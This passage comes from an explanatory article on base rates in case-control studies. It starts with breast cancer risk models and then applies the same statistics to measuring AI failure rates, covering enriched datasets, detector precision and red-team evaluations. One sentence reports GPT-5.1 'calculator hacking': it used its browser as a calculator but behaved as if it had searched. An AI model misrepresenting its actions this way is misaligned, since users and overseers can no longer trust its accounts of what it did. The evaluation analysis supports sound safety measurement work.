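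All five models ranked the women about equally well, with pooled AUCs of 0.57 to 0.58 after adjustment for age. The pooled ratios of expected to observed cancers (E/O) differed much more, ranging from 0.83 to 1.25, so one model predicted 17% too few cancers on average and another 25% too many. Overestimation was common among women with a predicted risk above 3%. The models used only classical risk factors, so these results do not show how well they would work with genetic or mammographic data.

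Brantley and colleagues found that calibration improved when they used separate incidence rates by race. In *Effect of race and ethnicity on advanced breast cancer risk prediction model*, which studied a different model, including race also improved calibration for Asian and Black women with annual screening. The E/O ratio was 1.00 in both groups when the model included race. Without race, it was 1.28 in Asian women and 0.61 in Black women.

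Women with a family history of breast cancer are more likely to need an accurate estimate, because they may be considering extra screening, drugs or surgery. Cochrane's *How accurate are breast cancer risk prediction models*, a systematic review from June 2026, pooled the results for four models in these women. It gives observed-to-expected ratios, and the table shows the inverse of each to match the E/O ratios elsewhere. The last column is the prediction interval, the range in which the E/O ratio of a new study would probably fall.

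| Model | Pooled E/O | C | 95% prediction interval for E/O |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gail | 0.94 | 0.61 | 0.57–1.54 |
| Tyrer-Cuzick, all versions | 1.16 | 0.62 | 0.75–1.79 |
| BOADICEA | 1.02 | 0.65 | 0.92–1.12 |
| BRCAPRO | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.49–0.98 |

The Gail model is well calibrated in this group on average, as Cochrane describes it, but the prediction interval means that in a new clinic it could plausibly predict 43% too few cancers or 54% too many. BOADICEA looks much more consistent, but its published intervals are incompatible. The confidence interval for its average observed-to-expected ratio extends to 1.17, while the prediction interval, which should be wider, stops at 1.09. The reviewers also judged most of the studies to have a high or unclear risk of bias.

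There is even less evidence for most newer models. *A systematic review of prediction models for risk of breast cancer*, from October 2025, found 107 studies that developed a new model. Only 18 reported a test in outside data, and only eight gave an observed-to-expected ratio.

### What an average risk can tell one woman

Many critics argue that a model with an AUC near 0.6 provides little information about an individual's risk, even if it correctly predicts the total number of cancers. Susan G. Komen's *Tools That Estimate Breast Cancer Risk*, a guide for patients, warns that "it's not clear what this risk means for any one woman".

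The Women's Health Initiative data support this objection. About 3.2% of the women in the highest fifth of predicted risk developed invasive breast cancer within five years, compared with about 1.3% in the lowest fifth. But 71% of the cancers occurred in women outside the highest fifth.

The 1.67% threshold does not separate women who develop cancer from those who do not very well either. Chlebowski and colleagues report that about half of the women who developed oestrogen-receptor-positive cancer, the type that tamoxifen helps to prevent, had a predicted risk above the threshold, as did about 35% of the women who did not develop it. For receptor-negative cancer, the model had an AUC of 0.50, no better than chance.

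The AUC improved only slightly when Chlebowski and colleagues added several more risk factors, including smoking, alcohol, body mass index and hormone use. Adding measurements of testosterone and anti-Müllerian hormone (a marker of the ovaries' remaining egg supply) helped a little more in *Breast cancer risk prediction in women aged 35–50 years*, raising the AUC from 0.553 to 0.581.

However, a doctor can use predicted risks to decide whether a drug is worth taking without knowing which women will develop cancer. In the prevention trial, tamoxifen prevented 49% of invasive breast cancers. A drug that prevented the same share of all breast cancers would prevent about 20 among 1,000 women with a five-year risk of 4%, and about five among 1,000 women of the same age with a risk of 1%. Side effects would be roughly as common in both groups, so the drug may be worthwhile only for the women at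 higher risk.

Researchers planning a prevention trial depend even less on discrimination, because they do not use the AUC to calculate how many cancers to expect. If they expect a five-year risk of 2% among 6,500 women in the placebo group, they will plan for 130 cancers. If the model overestimates risk as much as the original Gail model did in Navarre, only about 89 will occur, and the trial may be too small to show whether the drug works.

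Average risks can also guide screening. SciTechDaily's *Scientists Discover Better Way To Screen for Breast Cancer* describes the WISDOM trial, which compared annual mammograms with a schedule based on predicted risk in 46,000 US women and whose results appeared in December 2025. Under the risk-based schedule, the 26% of women at lowest risk delayed screening, 62% had it every two years, 8% had it every year, and the 2% at highest risk alternated between mammograms and MRI scans every six months. Advanced cancers did not become more common. The trial's models also used genetic data and breast density, so the result does not show that the Gail questions alone would be enough.

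Overestimating high risks may be a more serious problem for treatment decisions than weak discrimination. The USPSTF's 3% threshold for preventive drugs and Pfeiffer's 3.7% threshold for women in their early fifties who still have a uterus are both in the range where Brantley and colleagues found that overestimation was common. If the model overestimated the risk of a woman in Pfeiffer's group by as much as it did for the top tenth in Australia, a predicted 3.7% would mean a true risk of about 2.2%, and the drug would probably do her more harm than good.

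## What can be said when the base rate is uncertain or unknown?

An absolute risk estimated from case-control data can be wrong because of chance in the study or because the external rate does not fit the people it is applied to. Recruiting more participants reduces the effect of chance but does not correct the rate. Changing the rate can change the estimates substantially. For example, newer SEER rates raised the Gail model's expected number of cancers by about 18%. Without an external rate, the study can still set limits on how much risk differs between exposed and unexposed people, but not on the risks themselves.

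### How much of the error comes from chance

Benichou and Gail (1995) published methods for estimating absolute risks and their variances from case-control data. Langholz and Borgan (1997), in *Estimation of Absolute Risk from Nested Case-Control Data*, consider these methods most suitable for studies without matching. Such variance calculations usually use the delta method. The analyst works out how much the absolute risk changes when each estimate used to calculate it changes slightly, then combines these effects with the variances and covariances of the estimates.

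The covariances matter because the same participants supply both the relative risks and the baseline. In the low-risk town, where π is 0.1% and the study has 100 cases and 100 controls, an exposed person's risk is approximately the baseline risk multiplied by the odds ratio. On the log scale, the variance of the exposed person's risk is therefore

variance of ln(odds ratio) + variance of ln(baseline) + 2 × covariance = 0.1025 + 0.0125 − 0.0650 = 0.0500.

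The covariance is negative because π fixes the average risk in the town. If chance makes the odds ratio too high, the calculated baseline is too low, which partly compensates. Leaving out the covariance would give a 95% interval of 0.13% to 0.49% for the exposed person's risk, instead of the correct 0.16% to 0.39%.

The bootstrap avoids these formulas. A computer draws 100 cases at random from the original 100, with replacement, so some people appear more than once and others not at all. It does the same with the controls, then recalculates the absolute risk. After a thousand or more repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. Each repetition recalculates the odds ratio and the baseline from the same people, so the interval accounts for their covariance without a separate calculation.

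In *Effects of Risk factor modifications on projections of absolute breast cancer risk*, Petracci resampled case-control data in this way to get intervals for a Gail-type model. In *Variance computations for functionals of absolute risk estimates*, Pfeiffer and Petracci (2011) compared the bootstrap with a simple formula based on influence functions, which measure how much each participant shifts the estimate.

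To compute an interval for absolute risk in the iCARE software, Pal Choudhury and colleagues draw new relative risks from a normal distribution based on earlier studies and resample the people in the reference sample. They treat the incidence and death rates as exactly known. Ignoring random error in these rates is reasonable, since a registry rate based on 10,000 cases has a standard error of only about 1%. But the interval does not allow for a rate that comes from the wrong years or place.

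In a large study, omitting the uncertainty in π can matter more than everything the interval includes. With 10,000 cases and 10,000 controls from a bigger population with the same risks as the low-risk town, the variance of 0.05 falls to 0.0005. A standard error of 10% in π would add 0.01, which is a fifth of the variance due to chance in the small study but 20 times that in the large one.

### What a twofold error in π does

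Suppose the analyst uses a value of π that is half or twice the true one. Bayes' theorem then gives the following risks.

| | π half the true value | Correct π | π twice the true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-risk town, exposed | 0.125% | 0.250% | 0.499% |
| Low-risk town, unexposed | 0.031% | 0.063% | 0.125% |
| High-risk town, exposed | 6.0% | 11.6% | 21.7% |
| High-risk town, unexposed | 1.6% | 3.2% | 6.5% |

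In the low-risk town, halving or doubling π almost exactly halves or doubles every risk, because the odds of disease are proportional to π/(1 − π) and the disease is rare. In the high-risk town, doubling π raises an exposed person's risk by only 87%, because the increase gets smaller as the risk approaches its limit of 100%.

If π is wrong, a larger study gives a narrower interval around the wrong risk. For example, if π is twice the true value, a study with 10,000 cases and 10,000 controls gives an exposed person in a population like the low-risk town a 95% interval of 0.48% to 0.52%, when the true risk is 0.25%.

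### If π could be anything

The economist Charles Manski worked out what a case-control study can establish when the investigator knows nothing about π. King and Zeng summarise and extend his results. The risk itself can be anywhere between 0 and 1. If the odds ratio (OR) is above 1, the risk ratio lies between 1 and the odds ratio. The risk difference, which is the risk among exposed people minus the risk among unexposed people, lies between 0 and

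(√OR − 1) ÷ (√OR + 1).

The risk ratio approaches its limits at extreme values of π. It is close to the odds ratio when the disease is very rare, and close to 1 when almost everyone falls ill whether exposed or not.

The risk difference is close to 0 at both extremes and reaches a peak in between. Write o for the odds of disease among unexposed people, so that the odds among exposed people are OR × o. The difference between the two risks is

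(OR × o)/(1 + OR × o) − o/(1 + o),

which is largest when o = 1/√OR. At that point, the exposed risk is √OR/(√OR + 1) and the unexposed risk is 1/(√OR + 1), and subtracting one from the other gives the limit. For an odds ratio of 4, the two risks are 2/3 and 1/3, so the difference cannot exceed 33 percentage points. In the two towns' data, it would reach that value if π were 44%.

The short formula comes from King and Zeng. Manski's version required separate estimates of how common each exposure was among cases and among controls. These are difficult to get when there are many risk factors, and King and Zeng knew of no real study that had used his version. Theirs needs only the odds ratio, which an analyst can take directly from a logistic regression.

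The true risk difference is 0.19 percentage points in the low-risk town and 8.4 in the high-risk town. Both values fall within the formula's limits of 0 and 33 percentage points, but those limits are too wide to distinguish the two towns.

King and Zeng suggest that researchers may dislike these limits because the limits always include the value for no association, no matter how high the odds ratio is. But the risks are equal only if π is exactly 0 or 1, which is impossible in a population with both cases and non-cases. Apart from sampling error, the study therefore establishes that exposed people have the higher risk, but not whether the difference is large enough to matter.

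### If π lies within a known range

Researchers usually know something about how common a disease is, so King and Zeng ask them for the lowest and highest values of π they consider possible. The risks and the risk ratio move in one direction as π rises, so the analyst only needs to calculate them at the two ends of the range. For the risk difference, the analyst also has to check whether its peak falls inside the range.

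King and Zeng illustrate the method with Manski's hypothetical example, in which 60% of people with coronary heart disease smoke, compared with 49% of people without it. The odds ratio is 1.56.

| | π unknown | π between 5% and 15% |
|---|---|---|
| Smokers' risk | 0–100% | 6–18% |
| Non-smokers' risk | 0–100% | 4–12% |
| Risk ratio | 1–1.56 | 1.46–1.53 |
| Risk difference | 0–11 points | 2.1–5.6 points |

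(King and Zeng print 1.57 as the upper limit of the risk ratio, but the percentages in the example give 1.56.)

The highest possible risk for smokers is still about three times the lowest, because π varies by the same factor, but the risk ratio hardly changes. Combining opposite ends of different rows gives a risk ratio that no value of π can produce. For example, dividing the smokers' highest risk of 18% by the non-smokers' lowest risk of 4% gives about 4.5, but smokers have a risk of 18% only if π is 15%, and non-smokers then have a risk of 12%.

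A range of possible risks can be enough for a decision. Suppose the true incidence of breast cancer could be up to 20% lower or higher than the rate a model uses. A woman with a predicted five-year risk of 4% then has a risk between 3.2% and 4.8%, so she is above the USPSTF's 3% threshold for preventive drugs. For a woman with a predicted risk of 3.3%, the range is 2.6% to 4.0%, so her doctor would need a better incidence rate to know whether she qualifies.

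The calculation in the heart disease example doesn't account for chance. To do so, King and Zeng simulate many possible values of the regression coefficients, calculate both ends of the range each time, and take the outermost confidence limits. The resulting interval contains the true value at least as often as its stated confidence level, provided that π is within the range chosen for it.

King and Zeng applied the method to a study by Tumbarello and colleagues of bacterial pneumonia in patients with HIV, which had 350 cases and 700 controls. Earlier research had put π between 9.7% and 29%. King and Zeng assumed a 99% probability that π lay in this range and spread the remaining 1% over values outside it, up to 60%. The table gives 95% intervals for three of the four risk factors.

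| | Intravenous drug use | Smoking | Cirrhosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odds ratio | 1.44–2.70 | 1.81–3.64 | 1.01–2.49 |
| Risk ratio | 1.31–2.45 | 1.52–3.13 | 1.03–2.17 |
| Risk difference | 3–19 points | 5–27 points | 0–20 points |
| Risk without the factor | 5–26% | 5–26% | 8–31% |
| Risk with the factor | 10–38% | 13–47% | 10–50% |

The original article reported the odds ratios but nothing equivalent to the last three rows. These results are not adjusted for other risk factors, so the risk difference for smoking may not equal the amount of pneumonia that smoking causes.

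Most of the width of the risk intervals comes from uncertainty about π. Raising π from 9.7% to 29% multiplies everyone's odds of pneumonia by 3.8. The interval for smokers, from 13% to 47%, spans a factor of about 6 in the odds. On the log scale, π therefore accounts for roughly three quarters of that interval's width, and a larger study could have reduced only the remaining quarter.

The same approach works for studies that choose controls as each case occurs, where the missing information is the number of people at risk. In the earlier example with 20 cases and three controls for each, a woman with a relative risk of 4 had a risk of 0.32% if 10,000 women were at risk. If the analyst knows only that the number was between 5,000 and 20,000, her risk is between 0.16% and 0.64%, but the rate ratio is still 4.

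King and Zeng recommend that researchers justify their range for π in the methods section and report intervals for the risks or risk differences instead of the odds ratio. A reader who disagrees with the range can then see which assumption to change.

### Why case-control data cannot correct a prior for π

A Bayesian analyst goes further than a range and specifies a prior distribution, which expresses how plausible each value of π is before the study. This prior remains just as important however many people take part in a case-control study, whereas in most kinds of research the choice of prior matters less as data accumulate.

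Bayes' theorem updates the prior by multiplying the plausibility of each value of π by the probability of the data if that value is true. As the two towns showed, a case-control table is equally probable whatever π is, so every value is multiplied by the same number. The study therefore doesn't change the distribution for π, unless the prior linked π to the shares of cases and non-cases who were exposed.

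Suppose two analysts study the low-risk town, where the true π is 0.1%. One analyst's prior has a mean of 0.1% and the other's has a mean of 5%, and each gives their prior as much weight as data on 1,000 people. If they observe everyone in the town, 100 of the 100,000 people fall ill, and their estimates become 0.10% and 0.15%. If they instead run a case-control study, their estimates stay at 0.1% and 5%. They will agree closely on the odds ratio if the study is large, but one will still predict risks about 50 times as high as the other's.

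A prior chosen to be neutral can give even worse results. If every value of π from 0 to 1 is treated as equally likely, the prior average is 50%. With the exposure shares from the two towns, this prior gives an exposed person an average risk of 65%, although the true risk is 0.25% in one town and 11.6% in the other. King and Zeng object that an analyst who uses such a prior to express ignorance is assuming that the disease is common.

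The shape of the prior on π matters even within a limited range. If π is between 0.1% and 5%, a prior that weights every value equally has a mean of about 2.6%. A prior that weights every doubling of π equally has a mean of about 1.3%, so the predicted risks are roughly half as high.

King and Zeng strongly support priors based on valid information, such as a registry or a survey of a closely related population. When the analyst knows only a range, King and Zeng prefer to report the results for all priors within it. This avoids choosing a single prior that the data could never correct, but it makes the answer less precise.

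### Using relatives' disease histories

Participants in a case-control study often report which of their relatives have had the disease. *On Estimation of the Hazard Function From Population-Based Case–Control Studies* presents a method that uses this information to estimate the baseline hazard, and illustrates it with a prostate cancer study.

A simplified calculation shows why family histories contain information about π. Suppose every man has one brother, and the brothers as a group have the same risk as the men themselves. Write b₁ for the share of cases' brothers who had the disease and b₀ for the share of controls' brothers. Averaging over the population gives

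π = πb₁ + (1 − π)b₀, so π = b₀ ÷ (1 − b₁ + b₀).

If 19% of the cases' brothers and 9% of the controls' brothers had the disease, π is 0.09/0.90, or 10%. The numbers of cases and controls recruited do not affect this estimate. The published method estimates a hazard that can vary with age, but it also uses the relatives to estimate how common the disease is.

The result depends on accurate reports. If men knew about only 80% of their brothers' cancers, the two shares would fall to 15.2% and 7.2%, and the estimate of π would fall from 10% to 7.8%. Fathers and older brothers may also have lived when doctors diagnosed the disease less often. For rare diseases, the method needs a very large study. If a disease affects one man in 1,000, the brothers of 1,000 controls will include only about one case.

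### Using the population's exposure frequency

The exposed share of the whole population, P(X), is an average of the shares among cases and non-cases, which gives a formula for π:

P(X) = πp₁ + (1 − π)p₀, so π = (P(X) − p₀) ÷ (p₁ − p₀).

In both towns, p₁ is 50% and p₀ is 20%. P(X) is 20.03% in the low-risk town, so the formula correctly gives π = (20.03 − 20)/30 = 0.1%. In the high-risk town, P(X) is 21.5%, and the formula correctly gives π = (21.5 − 20)/30 = 5%.

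However, dividing by 30 percentage points multiplies any error in the survey by 3.3. If a survey finds 20.33% in the low-risk town instead of 20.03%, the estimate of π rises from the true value of 0.1% to 1.1%. If the survey finds 19.9%, the estimate is negative. In the high-risk town, a survey result that is one percentage point too high raises the estimate from 5% to 8.3%.

To estimate π to within half its true value with 95% confidence, a survey would need about 11,500 people in a population like the high-risk town, and about 27 million in one like the low-risk town. These numbers assume that p₀ and p₁ are known exactly. With only 100 controls, the standard error of p₀ is 4 percentage points, which alone gives the estimate of π a standard error of about 13 points. Even with enough people, a small difference in how the survey and the study ask about exposure could bias the estimate badly.

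Shi, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Statistical inference for case-control logistic regression via integrating external summary data*, apply the same idea to the averages of several risk factors at once. Their method needs only the published averages and the size of the outside study, whereas earlier methods required data on each person in that study. The method finds the logistic model and the value of π that best reproduce both the case-control data and the outside averages. It gives the averages less weight when they come from a small sample.

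In simulations where the true π was 6.7% or 11.6%, the average estimate of π was correct to three decimal places. The conditions were favourable, with at least 4,000 people in the case-control sample, at least as many in the outside sample, and risk factors strongly related to the outcome. Shi and colleagues describe their estimated standard errors as generally close to the actual variation between simulations. But the estimated standard error for the intercept was up to about two and a half times the actual variation, so the confidence intervals were often wider than necessary.

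They also tested the method on 752 people from a dataset on diabetes among Pima Indians, of whom 264 (35.1%) had diabetes. They split the dataset at random into two halves, drew 100 cases and 100 controls from one half, and took the average glucose level, number of pregnancies and body mass index from the other. Over 100 repetitions, the average estimate of π was 35.4%. Without the outside averages, the analysis returned the 50% share of cases the researchers had chosen.

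An average over 100 repetitions can be accurate even if individual estimates are not. The average intercept was −0.750, with an average estimated standard error of 0.341, compared with a standard error of 0.096 in an analysis of the full dataset. For a person with average values of all three risk factors, that intercept corresponds to a 32% risk of having diabetes, with a 95% interval from about 20% to 48%. The full dataset gives 30%, with an interval from 26% to 34%.

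The test was also easier than most real applications. Diabetes was common in this dataset, and the outside averages came from the same population and measurements as the case-control sample. With a separate survey, different equipment or participant selection could shift the averages. If a risk factor's average differs by one standard deviation between cases and non-cases, an error of 0.01 standard deviations in the outside average shifts the estimate of π by about one percentage point. A shift of that size would hardly matter in the diabetes data, but in the low-risk town it would be ten times the true value of π.

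## Can a dataset enriched with AI failures give the probability of failure in deployment?

Failures of an AI system, like cases of a rare disease, can be so uncommon that a random sample contains very few. If a chatbot gives a harmful answer in one conversation in 10,000, engineers would have to check about a million random conversations to find 100 harmful answers. They therefore often use an enriched dataset, in which failures, or inputs likely to cause them, are far more common than in ordinary use.

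Here, each conversation or task corresponds to a person, a failure is a case, and all use of the deployed system is the population. The base rate π is the share of uses in which the system fails, so engineers have to decide what counts as one use. If a system fails in one reply in 10,000, independently each time, a conversation with 20 replies has about a 0.2% chance of containing a failure.

What engineers need to know to estimate the failure rate depends on how they enriched the dataset.

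| How engineers built the dataset | What they need to estimate risks in deployment |
|---|---|
| They selected real conversations by outcome | The overall failure rate, or the sampling fractions |
| They selected real conversations by type of input | Each type's share of traffic |
| They wrote prompts to cause failures | No general correction exists |

### Real conversations selected by outcome

Suppose engineers draw 1,000 conversations at random from those in which a system failed and 1,000 from those in which it did not. They train a classifier on this dataset, and it gives a new conversation a score of 0.9. If the classifier is well calibrated for this mix, 90% of the conversations with that score in such a dataset are failures, so the odds of failure are 9 to 1.

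A score of 0.9 from a model trained on the enriched dataset corresponds to odds of failure of 9 to 1. Because the dataset has one failure for every success, engineers can convert these to deployment odds by multiplying them by π/(1 − π), where π is the failure rate in deployment. This has the same effect as correcting the intercept of a logistic model. If the system fails in one conversation in 100, the odds are 9 × 1/99 = 0.091, a probability of 8.3%. If it fails in one in 10,000, the odds are 9 × 1/9,999 = 0.0009, a probability of 0.09%.

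The correction requires a random sample of failures, which user reports do not provide. If users report 10% of the programs that don't run but only 1% of the false medical statements, the reports will over-represent programs that don't run tenfold relative to false medical statements. Knowing π does not remove this bias, because the two types of failure have different sampling fractions.

### Why an accurate detector can raise mostly false alarms

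The same arithmetic determines a detector's precision, which is the share of its flags that are correct. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (Singh, Verma and colleagues, 2026) calculates precision for detectors of AI-generated images. The paper's system combines five scores from three existing detectors. In a test on 1,000 photographs of real faces and 1,000 synthetic faces, the combined system and the best of the five scores each classified 94.7% of the images correctly.

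The combined system found 96.0% of the synthetic faces and wrongly flagged 6.6% of the real ones, while the best single score found 90.1% and wrongly flagged 0.7%. The Bayes formula for an exposed person's risk also gives the precision, which is the share of flagged images that are synthetic, if π is the share of all images that are synthetic, p₁ is the detection rate and p₀ is the false alarm rate.

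| Share of images that are synthetic | Precision of the combined system | Precision of the best single score |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 93.6% | 99.2% |
| 10% | 61.8% | 93.5% |
| 1% | 12.8% | 56.5% |
| 0.1% | 1.4% | 11.4% |

In the last row, 100,000 images would include 100 synthetic ones. The combined system would flag 96 of them, along with about 6,600 real photographs.

A detector that looks for AI failures has the same problem. With these error rates, it would flag 6.7% of conversations if only 0.1% were failures, so engineers who counted every flag as a failure would overestimate the rate by a factor of 67. They could subtract the expected false alarms, but they would need to know the false alarm rate precisely. An estimate of that rate from 1,000 successes, like the one from 1,000 real photographs, has a standard error of about 0.8 percentage points, which is eight times the true failure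 rate.

### When failures in deployment look different

These calculations change π but assume that failures and successes each have the same characteristics in deployment as in the dataset. Machine-learning researchers call this assumption label shift, because only the proportions of the two labels change.

Singh and colleagues give reasons to doubt that their error rates would hold elsewhere. The real and synthetic faces had different JPEG compression, so the detectors may have been partly detecting the compression. On a second set of 80 screenshots, no score performed distinguishably better than chance. If a detector is no better than chance, its precision equals the prevalence, π, so at a prevalence of 1% only 1% of the images it flags are synthetic.

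A new model can break the assumption even if it fails as often as the old one. Suppose 60% of the failures in a dataset involve a web search, compared with 5% of the successes, and π is one in 1,000. The corrected risk is 1.2% for conversations with a search and 0.04% for the others. The company then releases a model with the same π, but only 10% of its failures involve a search. The true risks are now 0.2% and 0.09%, so the old estimates are six times the true risk for conversations with a search and less than half the true risk for the rest.

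A new model may also fail in ways that the old one did not. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) report in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* that "calculator hacking" first appeared with GPT-5.1, which used its web browser as a calculator but behaved as if it had searched for information. A dataset of earlier models' failures would have contained no examples of this behavior.

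The users can change as well. Williams and colleagues list new applications, new third-party tools, world events and seasonal patterns among the reasons past conversations may not represent future ones. If a company that built its dataset from programmers' conversations starts selling the system to hospitals, both the failures and the successes will differ from those in the dataset.

### Prompts on which an earlier model failed

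Engineers often save the prompts that caused failures and test the next model on them. Because they chose these prompts by the old model's outcomes, the old model's failure rate is not enough to calculate the new model's. Suppose the old model failed in 20 of every 100,000 conversations, and the new model fails on 30% of the same prompts. Those prompts account for six failures per 100,000 conversations. The dataset does not show how often the new model fails in the other 99,980. If it fails in one in 10,000 of them, that adds about ten failures, for a total of about 16.

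OpenAI publishes results on one such set, Challenging Prompts. In its system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking, a report on the model's safety tests, OpenAI warns that the error rates do not represent average production traffic. Williams and colleagues compared the results with failure rates in ChatGPT. GPT-5.1 produced disallowed hateful content for 15.9% of the relevant test prompts and in 38.0 of every 100,000 replies to users. The rate on the test prompts was more than 400 times the rate in ChatGPT.

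Dividing other models' results by 400 would not work either. GPT-5.4 produced hateful content about as often in use, in 39.0 of every 100,000 replies, but for only 5.7% of the test prompts. Changes in what users asked may explain part of this difference. The test can also miss failures completely. GPT-5.4 produced no disallowed extremist content on the test prompts, but did in 4.6 of every 100,000 replies to users.

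### Real conversations selected by type of input

Engineers can also sample extra conversations on topics they consider risky, such as weapons or self-harm. In the following invented example, these topics make up 2% of traffic.

| | Risky topics | All other topics |
|---|---|---|
| Share of traffic | 2% | 98% |
| Conversations checked | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Failures found | 40 | 1 |
| Failures per 100,000 conversations of this type | 400 | 10 |
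| Contribution to the overall rate, per 100,000 | 8.0 | 9.8 |

Adding the two contributions gives an overall rate of 17.8 failures per 100,000 conversations. The pooled data contain 41 failures in 20,000 conversations, or 205 per 100,000, which overstates the rate by a factor of more than 11. The engineers can correct the estimate without knowing π in advance because they sampled at random within each group and know each group's share of traffic.

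This sample is good for finding failures, since 20,000 random conversations would contain only three or four. But it measures the overall rate slightly less precisely than a simple random sample of the same size (a standard error of 9.9 per 100,000, compared with 9.4), because more than half of the estimate depends on the single failure among the other topics. Checking about 2,300 risky conversations and 17,700 others would reduce the standard error to 7.8.

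The weights also have to be up to date. If risky topics grow from 2% to 4% of traffic and the failure rate for each type stays the same, the overall rate rises to 25.6 per 100,000. If the engineers check only risky topics, they have no estimate of the failure rate for the other 98% of traffic.

Williams and colleagues suggest a weighted design of this kind for very rare failures. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a random sample of one million. They therefore propose sampling more of the conversations likely to produce failures and correcting for the resulting bias. They caution that this would still miss failures that depend on new abilities or tools not used in old conversations.

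Researchers can also enrich the responses instead of the inputs. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) alter a model's internal activity to create an unsafe version that gives harmful answers more often. They sample answers from the unsafe version and weight each one by the original model's probability of giving it divided by the unsafe version's probability. For example, if the unsafe version gives a certain harmful answer once in 1,000 attempts and the original would give it once in a million, each occurrence counts as a thousandth of a failure.

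The weights can be computed because both models assign a probability to every answer. The result is the probability of a harmful answer to one prompt, so estimating the failure rate in deployment would still require a representative sample of prompts.

### Prompts written to cause failures

In red teaming, people or programs deliberately try to make a system misbehave. If a red team writes 100 prompts and 30 cause failures, the failure rate on those prompts is 30%. The team wrote the prompts rather than sampling them from real use, so they have no sampling fraction, and the engineers cannot weight them by its inverse. Some prompts may be so contrived that no user would send anything similar, and common requests that cause failures may be missing.

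Suppose the engineers learn from another source that the system fails in one conversation in 10,000. They know the average risk but still cannot use the red team's results to calculate the risk for a particular type of conversation. If 21 of the 30 failures involved role-play, this may only mean that the team liked writing role-play prompts. Role-play's share of failures in deployment could be 70% or close to zero. The case-control formulas require that share, and the red team's data do not provide it.

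Engineers could try to match each written prompt to a type of real request and weight it by that type's share of traffic. This works only if the written prompts cause failures about as often as real requests of the same type. A red team that has spent a week refining its wording will probably cause failures more often than an ordinary user asking about the same topic.

### Finding failures and comparing models

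Many uses of enriched datasets don't require a deployment rate. An engineer who wants to fix a fault needs examples of it, and 41 failures are more useful than three or four. A failure that a red team can reproduce also shows that the system is capable of it. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) separates this question from how often the failure occurs. If the procedure has a 1% chance of reporting a failure in a system incapable of it, a reproduced failure multiplies the odds that the system is capable by 100. A test that finds nothing hardly changes those odds when the failure is rare.

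Enriched datasets can also greatly reduce the number of prompts needed to compare models. Suppose engineers want an 80% chance of detecting that a new model fails half as often as the old one, with a one-sided significance level of 5%. If the old model fails on 8% of the prompts, they need about 430 prompts per model. If it fails on 20 per 100,000, which is more typical of ordinary use, they need about 186,000 per model.

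OpenAI uses its results this way in its September 2026 safety overview, where it states that its model GPT-6 Astra responded more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol to challenging requests from real use and human red teams.

But a model that does better on an enriched dataset will not necessarily fail less often in deployment. Williams and colleagues looked at 13 cases in which the rate of a type of disallowed content changed at least 1.5-fold between successive models. The Challenging Prompts results changed in the same direction in only seven of them. In three of the other six, the content was extremist and both models scored 0% on the test.

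The selection of prompts can also favour the newer model. If two models each fail in 20 conversations per 100,000, but in different ones, a dataset built from the older model's failures will make the newer one look much safer.

### What a test without failures can establish

Companies often report that a model produced no harmful answers in a test. Kaur, of APIsec Research Labs, calculates how much such a result can show. If a model fails on a share p of prompts like those in the test, and each prompt is an independent trial, the chance of no failures in n prompts is (1 − p)ⁿ.

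AdvBench, a widely used public set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. A model that fails on such prompts with probability p has a (1 − p)⁵²⁰ chance of passing all of them, which equals 5% when p is 0.57%. A test without failures therefore puts a 95% upper limit of about one in 174 on the failure rate for such prompts. A model with a lower failure rate has more than a 5% chance of passing.

| True failure rate on such prompts | Chance of no failures in 520 prompts | Prompts needed to make that chance less than 5% |
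|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 59.4% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 94.9% | 29,956 |

Kaur also calculates how much the result should change someone's mind. Suppose a regulator thinks that failure rates of 1% and 0.5% are equally likely. After 520 prompts without a failure, the probability of the higher rate falls from 50% to 7%. If the two possible rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, it falls only to 44%. The test therefore provides much less information about rare failures than about common ones.

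Kaur concludes that, at a failure rate of 1%, a test without failures provides stronger evidence than a test with one failure. Both results favour the lower rate in this comparison, because a model that failed on 1% of prompts would be expected to fail about five times in 520. This does not mean that passing such a test outweighs a reproduced example of a dangerous failure.

The upper limit of 0.57% assumes that the trials are independent. Many test sets contain variations on a few templates, and a model that refuses one version will often refuse the others. If the 520 prompts come in groups of ten and the correlation within groups is 0.1, they provide roughly as much information as 274 independent prompts, and the upper limit rises to about 1.1%. If a red teamer sends 100 prompts and adapts each one to the previous answer, Kaur counts the whole campaign as one trial.

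Sampling several answers to the same prompt creates a similar problem. Kaur cites Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, an earlier chatbot, which reports harmful answers to four of 328 prompts, or 1.2%. Anthropic had sampled five answers to each prompt but did not report how many of the 1,640 answers were harmful. The number was between four and 20, so the rate per answer was between 0.24% and 1.2%.

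A skilled red team can provide more evidence per trial if it usually causes failures in unsafe models but rarely in safe ones. In Kaur's illustration, a campaign causes failures in 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. If it finds no failures, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. If the campaign instead causes failures in 85% of safe models, the odds fall by a factor of only 1.5. A company therefore needs both rates to interpret the result, and Kaur reports that companies almost never publish even the rate for models known to be unsafe.

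Even a very large test can bound the failure rate only for prompts like those in the test. If the model fails mainly on requests that users often send but the test leaves out, it can pass the test and still fail in most conversations. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) states that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings.

Kaur measured how closely test prompts resemble ordinary use by comparing AdvBench and another public test set, HarmBench, with 9,089 real questions to chatbots. On a measure of similarity in meaning, the test prompts scored 0.19 with each other but only 0.055 with the real questions. This comparison does not show whether the test prompts resemble those of real attackers, which red teams usually try to imitate. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks that could be used to check this.

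## Where can a base rate for AI failures come from, and how accurate is it?

A cancer registry can supply a base rate because it records new cases in a known population under one definition of the disease. AI systems have no equivalent, so a company that wants a failure rate has to measure it. This requires a representative sample of use, a fixed definition of failure, and a denominator (the number of replies, conversations, users or tasks).

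A company can estimate the failure rate of a model already in use by drawing replies at random and counting the failures. It can't do this before it releases a model, when the rate would be most useful. Williams and colleagues tested a method called deployment simulation, which forecasts an unreleased model's failure rate from conversations that people had with an older one.

### Failures per reply, conversation or user

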